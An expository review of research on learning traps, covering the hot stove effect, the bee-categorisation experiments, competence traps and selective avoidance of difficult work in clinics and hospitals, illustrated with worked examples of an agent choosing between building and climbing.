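In these models, an agent that stays away from a domain keeps whatever knowledge it had. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) studies a case where the agent loses some of it. A firm repeatedly decides whether to keep a new employee for a second period, after seeing a noisy sign of the person's ability. If the employee stays, the firm can compare the next recruit with them. Each further retention makes the next judgement more precise, but a single dismissal returns precision to its starting level.

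Past acceptances then affect the next decision in two ways. Under what Meyer and Zwiebel call the stock effect, a firm that has accumulated more precision would lose more by rejecting a candidate, so it lowers its standard. Under the precision effect, the firm gives more weight to a more reliable sign, which spreads out its ratings and can raise or lower the share of candidates it keeps. Suppose candidates average zero and the firm keeps those it rates above 0.5. If its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, it keeps 16% of them, and if better information raises the standard deviation to 0.9, it keeps 29%. With a lenient standard of −0.5, the same improvement reduces the share from 84% to 71%.

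So when the standard is demanding, acceptances make further acceptances more likely, and two identical firms can end up appearing to have different policies. When the standard is lenient enough, the precision effect can dominate, so that acceptances make further ones less likely.

After a rejection, the firm in this model loses its ability to judge the next candidate. It does not form a low opinion of any lasting option, because the candidates are unrelated. A self-directed agent that stops climbing could similarly lose the experience that lets it tell an easy platform from an impossible one. The model's complete reset is an extreme assumption, though, and an agent that kept good notes would lose less.

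### Tests that make a good policy look bad

An agent can also keep testing an option and still reach the wrong conclusion about it, if it chooses badly when to test it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) shows this with a deliberately easy problem. In each round, the agent sees a set of numbers between zero and one, picks one, and receives that number as its reward. The agent compares two policies. One always takes the largest number. The other takes the smallest number above one half, or the largest number if none is.

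Taking the largest number is never worse than following the other policy. But suppose the agent mostly takes the largest when every number is below one half, and tries the other policy when some are above. It might then get 0.4 by taking the larger of 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.6 by taking the smaller of 0.6 and 0.9 under the worse policy. If it follows what psychologists call the law of effect and repeats whatever has gone with high rewards, it will adopt the worse policy. Similarly, an agent that tries climbing only on the island's highest point and building only on flat ground will learn little about how the two domains compare.

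Oesterheld and colleagues fix this by attaching a forecast to every policy. In their theory, a hypothesis consists of a recommended choice and a forecast of the reward it will bring. The agent also makes its own forecast in each round. To be rational, the agent must meet two conditions.

1. Over the long run, its own forecasts must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis goes on forecasting more than the agent itself expects, the agent must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the forecasts, without limit.

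In the example, a hypothesis that recommends the largest number and forecasts exactly that number always forecasts correctly, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times, regardless of when the tests occur. After the last rejection, the agent's own forecasts are at least as high as the largest number, and by the first condition the agent must earn that much on average.

The paper also describes an auction that meets both conditions. Hypotheses bid their forecasts for control of the next choice, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Poor forecasters run out of money, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so a bad record never permanently excludes one. Random assignment of tests, as in a medical trial, would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on having a source of randomness.

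This standard can conflict with Rothschild's. The optimal learner in the climbing example gives up for good after enough failures. Under this theory, the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that still forecasts 80% from climbing while the agent expects only 60% from building, however badly the earlier tests went. The standards differ because this one applies only in the limit. Tests can become so rare that the losses they cause vanish from a long-run average, but a learner who discounts the future cares most about early losses. The agent doesn't have to test everything, though. If building brings 75% and no hypothesis forecasts more than 60% from climbing, the agent need never climb.

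### The case for staying away

Sometimes an agent should avoid a weak domain even if it knows everything about its abilities. The strongest case is specialisation by comparative advantage, where each agent does the work that requires it to give up the least other work. Suppose agent A can complete eight building tasks or four climbs in an hour, while agent B can complete three of either. A is better at both, but A gives up two building tasks for each climb, while B gives up only one. If each agent splits an hour equally between building and climbing, together they complete 5.5 building tasks and 3.5 climbs. If B only climbs, and A spends an eighth of the hour climbing and the rest building, they complete seven building tasks and the same 3.5 climbs. So A should do very little climbing even though it is the better climber, as long as B is available to climb.

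An agent can also lose more from failure than it gains from success. If a failed climb loses twice as much as a successful one gains, an agent with a 60% chance of success loses, on average, 0.2 of a successful climb's gain per attempt, so it should not climb, however accurate its estimate is. Testing the estimate also risks that larger loss. Bandura's argument that persistence corrects fear was about threats that are fairly safe, so it doesn't apply to a surgeon deciding whether to attempt an unfamiliar operation.

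A short horizon is another reason to avoid a weak domain, because an agent with ten attempts left has little time to use what it learns. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) accounts for this with an objective that weighs the performance lost early on while learning and aims for good rather than perfect performance.

Simulations in *Cautious Exploitation* show a greedy rule beating exploration. Organisations chose among 100 options over 100 periods, and each choice either succeeded or failed. The best performers were strictly greedy and moved their beliefs only a tenth of the way towards each new result. They earned 21% less than they would have by choosing the best option every time, while equally slow learners who explored the most earned 44% less. The greedy organisations tried only seven or eight options and were more likely to get stuck on a mediocre one. But when they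 chose an option in the top tenth, they almost always chose it again in the next period, whereas the explorers did so only about 5% of the time.

This advantage depends on noisy results. When a single try revealed an option's true value in the simulation, a moderate amount of exploration did best. The advantage also depends on beliefs that keep responding to new results, so that a run of failures can still lead a greedy organisation to try another option. With ten options and beliefs based on plain averages, which change less as experience accumulates, some exploration was again better than none. The simulated options also don't improve with practice, so the result is about earning well from fixed abilities.

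### Telling specialisation from a trap

These defences suggest testing whether the agent would still avoid the domain if it knew exactly how good it is there now and how fast it would improve with practice, while its aims, the consequences of failure and the time it has left stayed the same. If so, the avoidance is sound specialisation; otherwise, the agent is in a trap.

The test applies only to the agent's choice, however the agent reached it. The optimal learner that abandons an 80% domain for a 60% one is therefore in a trap, even though it made no reasoning error.

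The builder with two failed climbs is a harder case. It believes it has no chance of succeeding at climbing, when its real chance is 60%. But if it succeeds at building 75% of the time, values the two kinds of success equally and would not improve much at climbing, it would still choose building if it knew its real chance. Its choice therefore passes the test even though its belief is false. The false belief would matter if the building work ran out, or if somebody relied on the agent's opinion to decide who should climb.

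In the opposite case, the agent's low estimate is correct. Suppose its true chance of success at climbing is 10%, but 50 climbs would raise this steadily to 90%, where it would stay. During those 50 climbs the agent would succeed about half the time, compared with 75% for building, and so lose 12 or 13 successes. Each later climb would gain 0.15 of a success over building. With fewer than about 130 attempts left, the agent should go on building, but with 1,000 left, it would finish about 130 successes ahead by learning to climb. Learning to climb can therefore be worthwhile for one agent but not for another with the same record and the same accurate estimate. Neither can tell from its past results which case applies to it, because two failed climbs contain almost no information about how fast it would learn.

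## How one failure comes to rule out a whole domain

Two failed climbs made the builder give up on climbing because it treated every platform on the island as the same kind of task. If it had kept a separate estimate for each platform, it would have given up on only one or two of them. The simple models of the hot stove effect don't include this generalization, because their learner keeps a separate average for each option.

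Agents rarely face exactly the same task twice, so they have to generalise, which *Unifying principles of generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) defines as applying limited experience to new situations. An agent that generalises from its successes will also generalise from its failures, and how widely it generalises from a failure depends on how it divides tasks into domains. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) gives the example of someone who tries a banana and bologna pizza and finds it awful. If this person concludes that fruit doesn't belong on pizza, they will never try pineapple and ham, which they would have loved. If they blame the bologna instead, they will miss out on much less.

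### The bee experiment

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience, and shows that people can fall into one by grouping things badly.

In their task, people saw one cartoon bee at a time and chose whether to approach or avoid it. The bees varied in four features, such as body pattern and number of legs, and each feature had two versions, which made 16 kinds of bee. Approaching a friendly bee earned one point and approaching a dangerous one lost three. People who avoided a bee earned no points and, in the main condition, didn't find out whether it was friendly.

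Two of the four features mattered. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of them, such as spots and antennae, so four of the 16 kinds were dangerous. Someone who knows this rule earns 12 points after encountering one bee of each kind. Someone who avoids all spotted bees also never gets stung, but misses four friendly kinds and earns eight points.

Many people settled on the simpler rule. Rich and Gureckis gave everyone a final test without feedback, and counted a person as following a rule if at least 30 of 32 choices fitted it. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) report in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* that about 20% followed the true two-feature rule, about 45% followed a one-feature rule, and the remaining third or so followed neither. They add that people with a one-feature rule were typically convinced they had mastered the task, which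 is understandable, since nothing ever went wrong for them.

In another condition, people found out whether a bee was dangerous even when they avoided it, and most discovered the true rule. The difference between the two conditions seems reliable. FORRT's entry on *The limits of learning* lists two successful replications, one of which found a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

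### Why the trap needs no bad luck

The basic hot stove effect starts with an unlucky result from an option whose results vary. In the bee task, however, each kind of bee always has the same effect. A person could learn the effect of all 16 kinds by approaching each one once, and would lose no points overall, since the 12 points gained would cancel the 12 lost.

*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) explains how an early failure can lead people to avoid a whole category. Suppose a spotted bee with antennae stings a learner, who blames the spots. The learner starts watching body patterns and stops noticing antennae, so all spotted bees look alike. Half of them sting, seemingly at random, so the learner avoids them all and never gets the evidence that antennae matter too.

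Given that grouping, avoiding spotted bees is the right choice. Approaching one spotted bee of each kind would gain four points and lose 12, an average loss of one point per bee. This estimate is already accurate for spotted bees as a group, so more tries would not correct it as they would after an unlucky start. To do better, the learner would also have to notice which spotted bees had stung. Similarly, an agent that fails only when it climbs high platforms while carrying a rock might conclude that it is bad at climbing high platforms and stop climbing them even empty-handed.

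In their 2015 paper, Rich and Gureckis tested this account with simulated learners, using a standard model of how people learn categories. The learners kept avoiding some good options when they shifted their attention towards features that seemed useful and saw results only for what they approached. This bias disappeared when the learners could not shift their attention. It also disappeared when they saw the same number of results but on randomly selected trials, so the bias came from which results they saw rather than how many. When they saw every result, shifting attention improved their performance.

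An experiment with 101 people, again using bees, had similar results. By the end of training, people who saw results only for the bees they approached were as good at avoiding dangerous bees as people who saw every result, but they also avoided more friendly ones. In the final test, they chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the other group. On average, 83% of their choices fitted a one-feature rule, compared with 74% in the other group. (Someone using the true rule would score 75%, because the two rules agree on 12 of the 16 kinds of bee.) They also guessed that 36% of bees were dangerous, while the other group guessed 28%. The true figure was 25%.

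### How early experience sets the trap

If the trap depends on which feature the learner first blames, the order of early experiences should matter. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, with 456 people and a version of the task that had three features instead of four.

Suppose the dangerous bees are those with two legs and dots. In the order meant to promote the trap, people first met six-legged bees, striped and dotted, which were all safe. Then they met two-legged dotted bees, which stung. At that point, the number of legs alone predicted which bees were dangerous. The two-legged striped bees, which were safe, appeared only after this sequence had run three times. In the order meant to prevent the trap, people met all the safe combinations before the first dangerous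 bee. A third group saw the bees in random order. The table shows which rule people followed in the final test.

| Results shown | Early order | Two-feature rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for approached bees | Random | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Only for approached bees | Promoting | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Only for approached bees | Preventing | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| For every bee | Random | 72% | 5% | 23% |
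| For every bee | Promoting | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| For every bee | Preventing | 84% | 4% | 13% |

The promoting order doubled the share of people in the trap, but only when people did not see the result for a bee they avoided. The preventing order did not reliably help. In a repeat with more abstract pictures, it reduced the use of one-feature rules but did not increase the use of the true rule.

A one-feature rule is hard to dislodge partly because it works fairly well. Among people who saw results only for the bees they approached, those who mostly used the true rule went from 50 points to an average of 123. Those who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with an average of 98, and those with no clear rule finished with 85. So a remedy that only disrupts simple rules can leave people worse off. In 2018, Rich and Gureckis tried three remedies: making the results partly random, hiding some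 features at random, and giving each bee distinctive markings. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that any drop in the use of one-feature rules came with a drop in the use of the true rule.

Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs, so that the special combination earned three points and every other bee lost one. In their first experiment, 52% of people then found the two-feature rule. In the second experiment, only 27% did, compared with 17% to 28% under the usual payoffs, but very few ended up with a one-feature rule.

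They suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention. Another, simpler explanation is that the reversed payoffs let people see their mistakes. Under these payoffs, someone with a one-feature rule approaches eight kinds of bee and loses a point every time on four of them. The rule is as wrong as before and earns the same eight points, but the mistakes are now bees the person approaches.

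### Why children do better

Liquin and Gopnik turned the task into a game in which placing some wooden blocks on a machine earned a reward and placing others brought a penalty. The 42 adults in the first study fell into the trap, as expected. In the second study, children aged four to seven explored more than adults and learned the true rule better.

The third study suggests that children explore more because they are more willing to risk another bad result, rather than because they draw different conclusions from the first. After one block caused a loss, children and adults both predicted that a similar block would too, but children were more likely to try it anyway. In the fourth study, children learned like adults when shown the kind of evidence adults usually collect, and adults learned like children when shown the kind children collect. The adults could therefore learn the rule, but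 they hadn't collected the evidence for it themselves.

The children used what they learned to earn more, but their extra exploration meant that they exploited this knowledge less efficiently than adults did.

### Watching someone else

Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, but they can often see what others choose. Budiono and colleagues had people learn alone first, then continue alongside a partner whose choices they could see but whose results they couldn't. In their first experiment, which paired real people, only seven trapped learners happened to get a partner who knew the true rule, and one of the seven escaped.

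In the second experiment the partners were computer programs. A third of the 25 trapped learners whose partner followed the true rule escaped, compared with none of the 19 who continued alone. Fewer than 10% escaped when the partner followed the other one-feature rule, for instance avoiding bees with antennae when the learner avoided bees with spots. That partner still provided useful evidence, because it approached exactly the friendly bees that the learner avoided.

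Part of the difficulty was working out the partner's rule. In a third experiment, learners also saw the partner's rule described in words. Of the trapped learners, 80% escaped after seeing the true rule, and over 30% escaped after seeing the other one-feature rule. But more than 15% of those shown the other one-feature rule adopted it and became trapped in that rule instead.

Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, found that more learners escaped without any description. Their participants watched 32 of another player's choices in a row and then went back to learning alone. Nearly 40% of trapped learners escaped after watching a player who used the true rule, and about 30% after watching one who used the other one-feature rule. Hayes and colleagues think that seeing the choices together made the rule easier to infer. The bees in their experiments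 also had three features instead of four, which probably helped. In both sets of experiments, though, most trapped learners who only watched someone use the true rule stayed trapped.

Showing people every result works much better in these tasks, but it doesn't always correct their beliefs. Bordalo (2025), in *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"*, describes an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which people repeatedly judged whether someone had a disease. Although they knew that the disease was rare and the test accurate, and learned the true answer each time, they still gave too little weight to the rarity of the disease for up to 200 rounds. People who received no statistics formed more accurate beliefs, perhaps because they paid more attention to the results. Bordalo argues that how people use information matters more than how much of it they have.

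### When generalisation rescues an agent

Generalisation can also help the agent, because success in one domain can raise its estimate of how well it would do in a related domain it has been avoiding. An agent that judges each task separately can't benefit in this way.

Suppose the island has low platforms and high ones. Each kind is either easy for the agent, with an 80% chance of success, or hard, with a 20% chance, and the agent starts by thinking these equally likely. It then fails twice on high platforms, which lowers its estimated chance of success on them from 50% to 24%. How much this changes its estimate for low platforms, which it has never tried, depends on how likely it thinks it is that both kinds are easy or both are hard. The last column shows its estimate for high platforms if it later becomes certain that low ones are easy.

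| Chance that the two kinds match | Estimate for low platforms after the two failures | Estimate for high platforms once low ones prove easy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated) | 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 34% | 32% |
| 95% | 26% | 53% |

The more closely the agent thinks high and low platforms are linked, the more its failures on high platforms lower its estimate for low ones, which it hasn't tried, and the more a success on low platforms would raise its estimate for high ones. Suppose the agent can also build, with a 45% chance of success, and is greedy, meaning it always picks the option it thinks is most likely to succeed. If it thinks the two kinds of platform are unrelated, it will try low platforms, but what it learns there won't change its estimate for high ones. If it thinks they are 95% likely to match, success on low platforms would bring it back to high ones, but it tries neither because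 its estimate of 26% is below the 45% for building.

So the agent needs evidence from a related domain that it hasn't given up. It might have practised on low platforms before it tried a high one, or somebody might assign it some low platforms now. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final estimate, but it does affect whether the agent gets that evidence. An agent that has already learned that low platforms are easy, and thinks a match 95% likely, would still estimate its chances on high platforms at 53% after two failures there, and would keep climbing.

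It also matters whether tasks that look alike really are alike. *How generalization relates to the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (2023) makes this point about foraging animals, whose usual search strategy works only if nearby places yield similar amounts of food. This assumption fails in the bee task, where bees that share a conspicuous feature can have opposite effects. The mistake is most likely to last when it leads an agent to underestimate its chances, as when it wrongly expects low platforms to be as hard as high ones.

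The size of the penalty matters too. In the bee task, a sting takes away three times as many points as a friendly bee gives, so a learner who notices only spots has good reason to avoid all spotted bees. If a sting took away only half a point, spotted bees would be worth a quarter of a point each on average. The same learner would keep approaching them and have many more chances to notice the antennae.

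## The competence trap: how neglect turns a false belief into a real gap

Practice doesn't change the reward an option gives in the bee task or in the simple models of the hot stove effect, but it does improve skills. As the builder with two failed climbs keeps building, it gets better at building while its climbing stays the same.

This creates a second danger, the competence trap (many papers write "competency trap"). An agent gets so good at a familiar activity that a potentially better one, which it has never practised, no longer seems worth trying. The standard account is Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988), a review of how firms and other organisations learn from experience. Levitt and March point out that an organisation learns which routine to use while also learning how to use it well. Simpler theories describe it as trying out several routines and gradually adopting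 the ones that work, as if the routines themselves were fixed. An office that settles on one software system also becomes skilled at that system. If it later compares the system with a rival, the difference in results reflects the office's practice as well as the quality of the software.

This kind of specialisation is usually an advantage. It becomes a trap when good results with an inferior procedure lead the organisation to keep using it, so that it never gets enough experience with the superior procedure for that to become rewarding.

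The hot stove effect depends on a false belief, but in a competence trap all of the agent's estimates can be correct. An agent that knows it succeeds at building 86% of the time and at climbing 60% of the time is right to choose building, given its present skill. This is true even if practicing climbing as much as it has practiced building would have made it better at climbing than it now is at building. A few more climbs would not change its choice, because it would succeed in about 60% of them, as it expected.

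### Twenty practices

Suppose an agent starts with a 60% success rate in each of two domains, A and B. Every practice in A closes 5% of the remaining distance to 100%, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Every practice in B would close 10%. After *n* practices, the success rates are

A: 1 − 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ

B: 1 − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ

Suppose also that the agent always knows its current success rates exactly and follows a greedy rule. The two rates start out equal, so it picks at random. If it picks A, its success rate there rises to 62% while B stays at 60%, so it keeps picking A. After 20 practices, its success rate is 86% at A and still 60% at B. If it had practiced B 20 times instead, it would have reached 95% there.

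So a coin toss decided the outcome, without any estimation error. Levitt and March similarly describe competence traps as converting "almost chance actions based on small differences into stable arrangements".

Whether the agent should now switch is less obvious. Both success rates approach 100%, so one way to compare the domains is to count the failures the agent can expect if it keeps practising forever. Starting fresh, it can expect eight failures in A (0.4 divided by 0.05) and four in B (0.4 divided by 0.1). If it switches later, it will still start B at 60% and can expect four failures there, but each practice in A reduces the number left in A.

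| Practices in A so far | Success rate in A | Failures to come if it stays in A | Failures to come if it switches to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 69% | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 76% | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 79% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 14 | 80% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 86% | 2.9 | 4.0 |

An agent with unlimited time should switch at any point up to the 13th practice. From the 14th onwards it should stay, however long it has left. With limited time, switching stops being worthwhile sooner. After ten practices, for example, it is worthwhile only if the agent has at least 33 attempts left.

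Under the earlier test, specialisation is sound if the agent would still avoid a domain knowing its present skill there and how fast it would improve. By that test, this agent is in a trap for its first 13 practices but not afterwards. It leaves the trap only because it has practised A so much that switching to B is no longer worthwhile. It will still end up with four more failures than if it had picked B at the start.

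The loss is this small because A eventually becomes as good as B. Levitt and March mainly have in mind procedures that differ in their potential, and then the loss continues. Suppose the agent has already reached A's maximum success rate of 90%, while B still starts at 60% and approaches 100%. If the agent switched, each of its first 14 attempts at B would be less likely to succeed than an attempt at A, and it would lose about 1.7 successes in total. It would make up this loss after about 40 attempts and be six successes ahead after 100, but a greedy agent never switches.

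Manufacturing gives some idea of how far behind a better method can start. Levitt and March review studies, beginning in the 1930s, of the labour needed to build aircraft frames. The cost of the *n*th frame was roughly

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*⁻ᵃ

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first frame and *a* is a constant. Later studies found the same pattern for many products, though the speed of learning varied a great deal. If *a* is 0.32, every doubling of experience cuts the cost by about a fifth. Now imagine a factory that has made 1,000 units by an old method and could change to a new one that costs half as much at every level of experience. The first unit made the new way would cost about four and a half times as much as the latest one made the old way, and the factory would have to make about 115 units before the new method matched it. A manager who judged the two methods by a short trial would keep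 the worse one.

### When the false belief comes true

The hot stove effect can lead an agent into a competence trap. Suppose the agent with domains A and B chose A because it wrongly believed it could not succeed at B. At that point it was equally good at both, and learning the truth about B would have removed its reason for preferring A.

After 20 practices in A, the agent's belief that it has no chance at B is still false, because it would succeed 60% of the time, but its belief that it is *worse* at B than at A is now true. The agent at first only imagined a gap, of 60 percentage points, and now there is a real gap of 26. Correcting its estimate for B would no longer change its choice. Someone who tested the agent only at this stage would find the difference in skill but could not tell from the test that it began with a mistaken belief.

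The example assumes that a neglected skill stays the same. If it fades instead, the false belief comes closer to being true, because the neglected skill gets worse while the practiced one improves. Levinthal and March give a similar warning that learning in one domain can, in the longer run, weaken the capacity to adapt in others.

### What makes the trap more likely

Levitt and March expect the most damage where newer routines are better than older ones, because an organisation has then become good at the old routine before it encounters the new one. They don't expect an inferior routine to survive if the difference in potential is large. In the example, the greedy agent is trapped when the alternative is better only after practice. It succeeds at A 90% of the time, and it would switch to a new domain immediately if it knew it would succeed there 95% of the time as a beginner.

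An agent that learns quickly within the new routine faces less risk because the bad early period is short, but one that quickly decides which routine to use faces more, because it commits before it has practised the alternatives. In the 20-practice example, an agent that practised once in each domain before choosing would have success rates of 62% and 64%. If it knew these rates exactly, it would choose B, but a real agent has to estimate them from successes and failures, and it would need thousands of attempts to tell them apart. After ten practices in each domain, the rates would be 76% and 86%, a much easier difference to notice.

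Levinthal and March use Ford as their example of a firm that specialised too far. Ford drove down the cost of its Model T, but when it had to switch to the Model A, it found the transition extraordinarily difficult and shut its factory for a considerable period. They also argue that an organisation needs some competence in a new technology to judge its importance. An organisation that neglects a field therefore becomes less able to see what it is missing. Waiting until the skill is necessary is also risky, because by then there may be no time to acquire it.

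Preferences can change along with skill. Levinthal and March observe that people develop their tastes for opera, ballet and baseball at the same time as their competence at them. This is a problem for the test of sound specialisation, which holds the agent's aims fixed. An agent that has come to care only about building would pass the test, even if it cares only because it has done so much building.

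### Clinics that take difficult patients

Field evidence for the trap must show that avoiding difficult work slows learning, not just that people avoid it. In *Selection at the gate*, Stan and Vermeulen (2013) looked for this effect by following British fertility clinics over time. A clinic can raise its success rate by accepting the most promising patients, a practice they call selection at the gate. Other things being equal, a selective clinic should report better results than one that also takes difficult cases.

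Stan and Vermeulen predicted that the advantage would not last, and the data supported them. Clinics with more difficult cases improved faster, and their success figures gradually compared favourably with those of the selective clinics. Stan and Vermeulen argue that difficult cases make staff experiment, talk to one another and write down what they have learned.

This goes further than the example with domains A and B, where practice in one doesn't help the other. If a clinic learns things from difficult patients that also help it treat ordinary ones, turning the difficult ones away also slows its progress with the ordinary ones.

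The clinics with difficult patients started at a disadvantage in these figures, so their catching up is impressive. But the patients may not have been the cause. Nobody assigned difficult cases to clinics at random, and a clinic that accepts them may have more ambitious doctors or closer links to research, either of which could help it learn faster whatever patients it saw.

A clinic can also improve without taking on more difficult cases itself. *Getting Down to Business* examines what happened when chains bought independent American fertility clinics. After the purchase, the number of treatment cycles rose by 27.2% and the live birth rate by 13.6%. The study attributes the improvement to resources and knowledge from the chains, not to a change in which patients the clinics accepted. The chains provided protocols and training, and held meetings at which clinics reviewed complex cases together.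 So a clinic can learn some of the lessons of difficult cases without treating those cases itself.

### Doctors who pick easy patients

A hospital emergency department is a good place to study how people choose their work, because patients arrive unpredictably and doctors often pick the next one themselves. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) analysed two years of records from one large hospital on the East Coast of the United States, covering more than 90,000 visits. A nurse assessed each patient on arrival and added them to a shared queue that the doctors could see. The researchers reconstructed who was waiting each time a doctor chose a patient. They counted patients with less severe conditions as easy cases, which made up 18% of the total.

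Doctors cared for 4.3 patients at once on average. Each extra patient raised the odds that a doctor's next pick would be an easy case by 18%. For a doctor who would otherwise pick an easy case 18% of the time, the chance rises to about 21% with one more patient and 30% with four more. Picking easy cases helped in the short run because those patients left sooner.

To look for a longer-term cost, KC and colleagues estimated how strongly extra patients pushed each doctor towards easy cases, and then divided the doctors into two halves. Those in the more strongly affected half took 5.6% longer per patient, after adjustment for the difficulty of the case. On an average visit of 3.2 hours, that is about 11 minutes. They also brought in less money. The hospital measures each visit in units that reflect the doctor's time, effort and skill, and their visits averaged about 0.29 units less, compared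 with an overall average of 5.15. (The units depend on the patient's diagnosis, so some of this difference may only mean that their patients were simpler to treat.)

KC and colleagues interpret the slower work as a sign of missed learning, because doctors who leave difficult cases to others get less practice at them. But this part of the study compares different doctors over the same two years, so it does not show that anyone became slower, or improved less, after choosing easy patients.

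The slowness may well have come first. A doctor who takes a long time over difficult patients has a good reason to leave them to a faster colleague when the department is busy, and because of comparative advantage this might even be best for the hospital. Inexperience could make a doctor both slow and cautious. An emergency doctor may also lose some of the time studying the queue to choose a patient, which keeps about four others waiting. KC and colleagues cite a study by Ibañez and others in which radiologists who rearranged their queue of scans worked more slowly, and they think the likely reason is the time spent searching.

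The journal version, *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to testing the trap and uses six years of data instead of two. After adjustment for the complexity of the work, doctors who turned to easy cases under pressure had lower output, although they had appeared to see more patients per shift before the adjustment. Doctors' service times also improved less with easy cases than with hard ones. Unlike the 5.6% difference, this last result is about learning, but it is still an association. Doctors who would have learned slowly anyway may be the ones who choose easier work. Assigning difficult patients at random would separate this explanation from the trap.

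Both versions also include laboratory studies, but the hospital data are more trustworthy. Staats describes who handled the data in a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who worked with Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School give this information for their joint papers. According to the statement, Gino had no part in collecting, analysing or reviewing the hospital data, but was responsible for the laboratory data and their analysis. Staats and the two other co-authors all report that they never had the raw laboratory data.

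The doctors in the hospital study turned to easy patients because they were busy, and the researchers did not examine whether earlier failures played any part. So the study is much more relevant to what happens to someone who avoids difficult work than to the claim that people avoid what they once failed at.

JournalFeed's *Do residents cherry-pick patients?* (2016) summarises a separate study of residents, who are doctors still in training. They signed up faster for patients with complaints such as an ankle injury or wrist pain than for those with abdominal pain or numbness. The study could not determine whether they preferred simple problems or disliked something about the others. Either way, being selective probably harms residents more than experienced doctors, because residents are there to learn. An article from the Wisconsin School of Business gives the example of a resident who likes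 treating knee injuries, picks up as many as possible, and leaves with a less rounded education.

### Beginners expect to learn too slowly

An agent could avoid the competence trap if it knew how fast it would improve at the neglected activity. It can only find this out directly by practising, and people's forecasts of their own improvement seem to be especially poor just after they start.

Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, gave 48 people four five-minute rounds of mirror tracing. The task was to draw a line between the outlines of two stars, one inside the other, while looking only at the reflection in a mirror. Participants forecast how many stars they would complete in each round, first after reading the instructions and again after trying the task for two minutes. Part of their pay could depend on the accuracy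 of their forecasts.

| Average stars completed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before trying | 8.5 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| Forecast after two minutes' practice | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Actual result | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 17.3 |

Before trying the task, people were too optimistic about the first round. Two minutes of practice made them too pessimistic about every round, and especially about how much they would improve. They expected to complete 3.3 more stars in the last round than in the first, but completed 11.4 more. Their forecasts became accurate by the final round, but outside the laboratory many people would have given up by then.

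Billeter and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine doing a task automatically while it still demands slow, deliberate effort. In another experiment, the researchers told 25 students who had just tried mirror tracing that people at this stage usually do better than they predict. The students raised their average forecast for the first round only from 5.3 stars to 5.4, and then completed 8.3. For the last round they forecast 9.5 and completed 24.2. Several said afterwards that they had already allowed for the effect.

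The pessimism sometimes begins only after the first try. When 82 students learned a quick way to fold T-shirts from a 40-second video, they were still too optimistic after practising along with it. Those who had received no warning about forecasting errors expected to fold their first two shirts in 62 seconds and took 145. After that first full round they became too pessimistic, expecting to take 54 seconds and taking 43.

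The ordinary typewriter keyboard is a standard example of the competence trap, and Levitt and March mention it as a familiar case of a technology that persists although it may be far from the best. Billeter and colleagues asked 33 students what a keyboard with the best-known rival layout, Dvorak, was worth to them. The average answer fell from $8.30 before they tried it to $6.58 after one round of typing, as we would expect if a discouraging start makes people undervalue a skill they could acquire. But the students made no forecasts, so the lower price may only reflect how awkward they found the keyboard. Researchers also dispute whether Dvorak is any faster, so the ordinary keyboard may not be inferior.

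Pessimism of this kind would make a competence trap harder to leave, even for an agent that looks ahead. In the earlier example, the agent has reached its limit of 90% in A and would start B at 60%. Each practice in B actually closes 10% of the remaining distance to 100%, so switching produces more total successes than staying after about 40 attempts. If the agent is roughly as pessimistic as the mirror tracers and thinks each practice will close only 3%, it will calculate that this takes about 130 attempts. With 100 attempts left, it will expect to lose about three successes by switching, when it would actually gain six.

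## Self-assessment from a record of chosen tasks

Like the builder with two failed climbs, an agent can be too pessimistic about a neglected domain and too optimistic about itself overall.

Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 90% in a strong domain and 50% in a weak one, and it makes nearly all of its 100 attempts in the strong domain.

| | Attempts | Successes | Agent's estimate | Truth |
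|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong domain | 95 | 86 | 91% | 90% |
| Weak domain | 5 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Overall | 100 | 88 | 88% | 70% on an even mix |

An agent with these abilities that splits its attempts 95 to five should expect exactly 88 successes, so the 88% isn't due to luck. It is 18 percentage points above the 70% expected from an even mix of tasks because the strong domain's share is 45 points larger and the two true rates differ by 40 points (0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18). The 40% does depend on luck, since one more success in the weak domain would have made it 60%. But that success would have raised the overall record only from 88% to 89%, so the error about the weak domain barely shows in the total.

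How confident this agent seems depends on the question. It will answer 88% if someone asks for its success rate. If the question is how it would do on an even mix of the two domains, it might average its estimates for each and answer 65%, which is five points too low.

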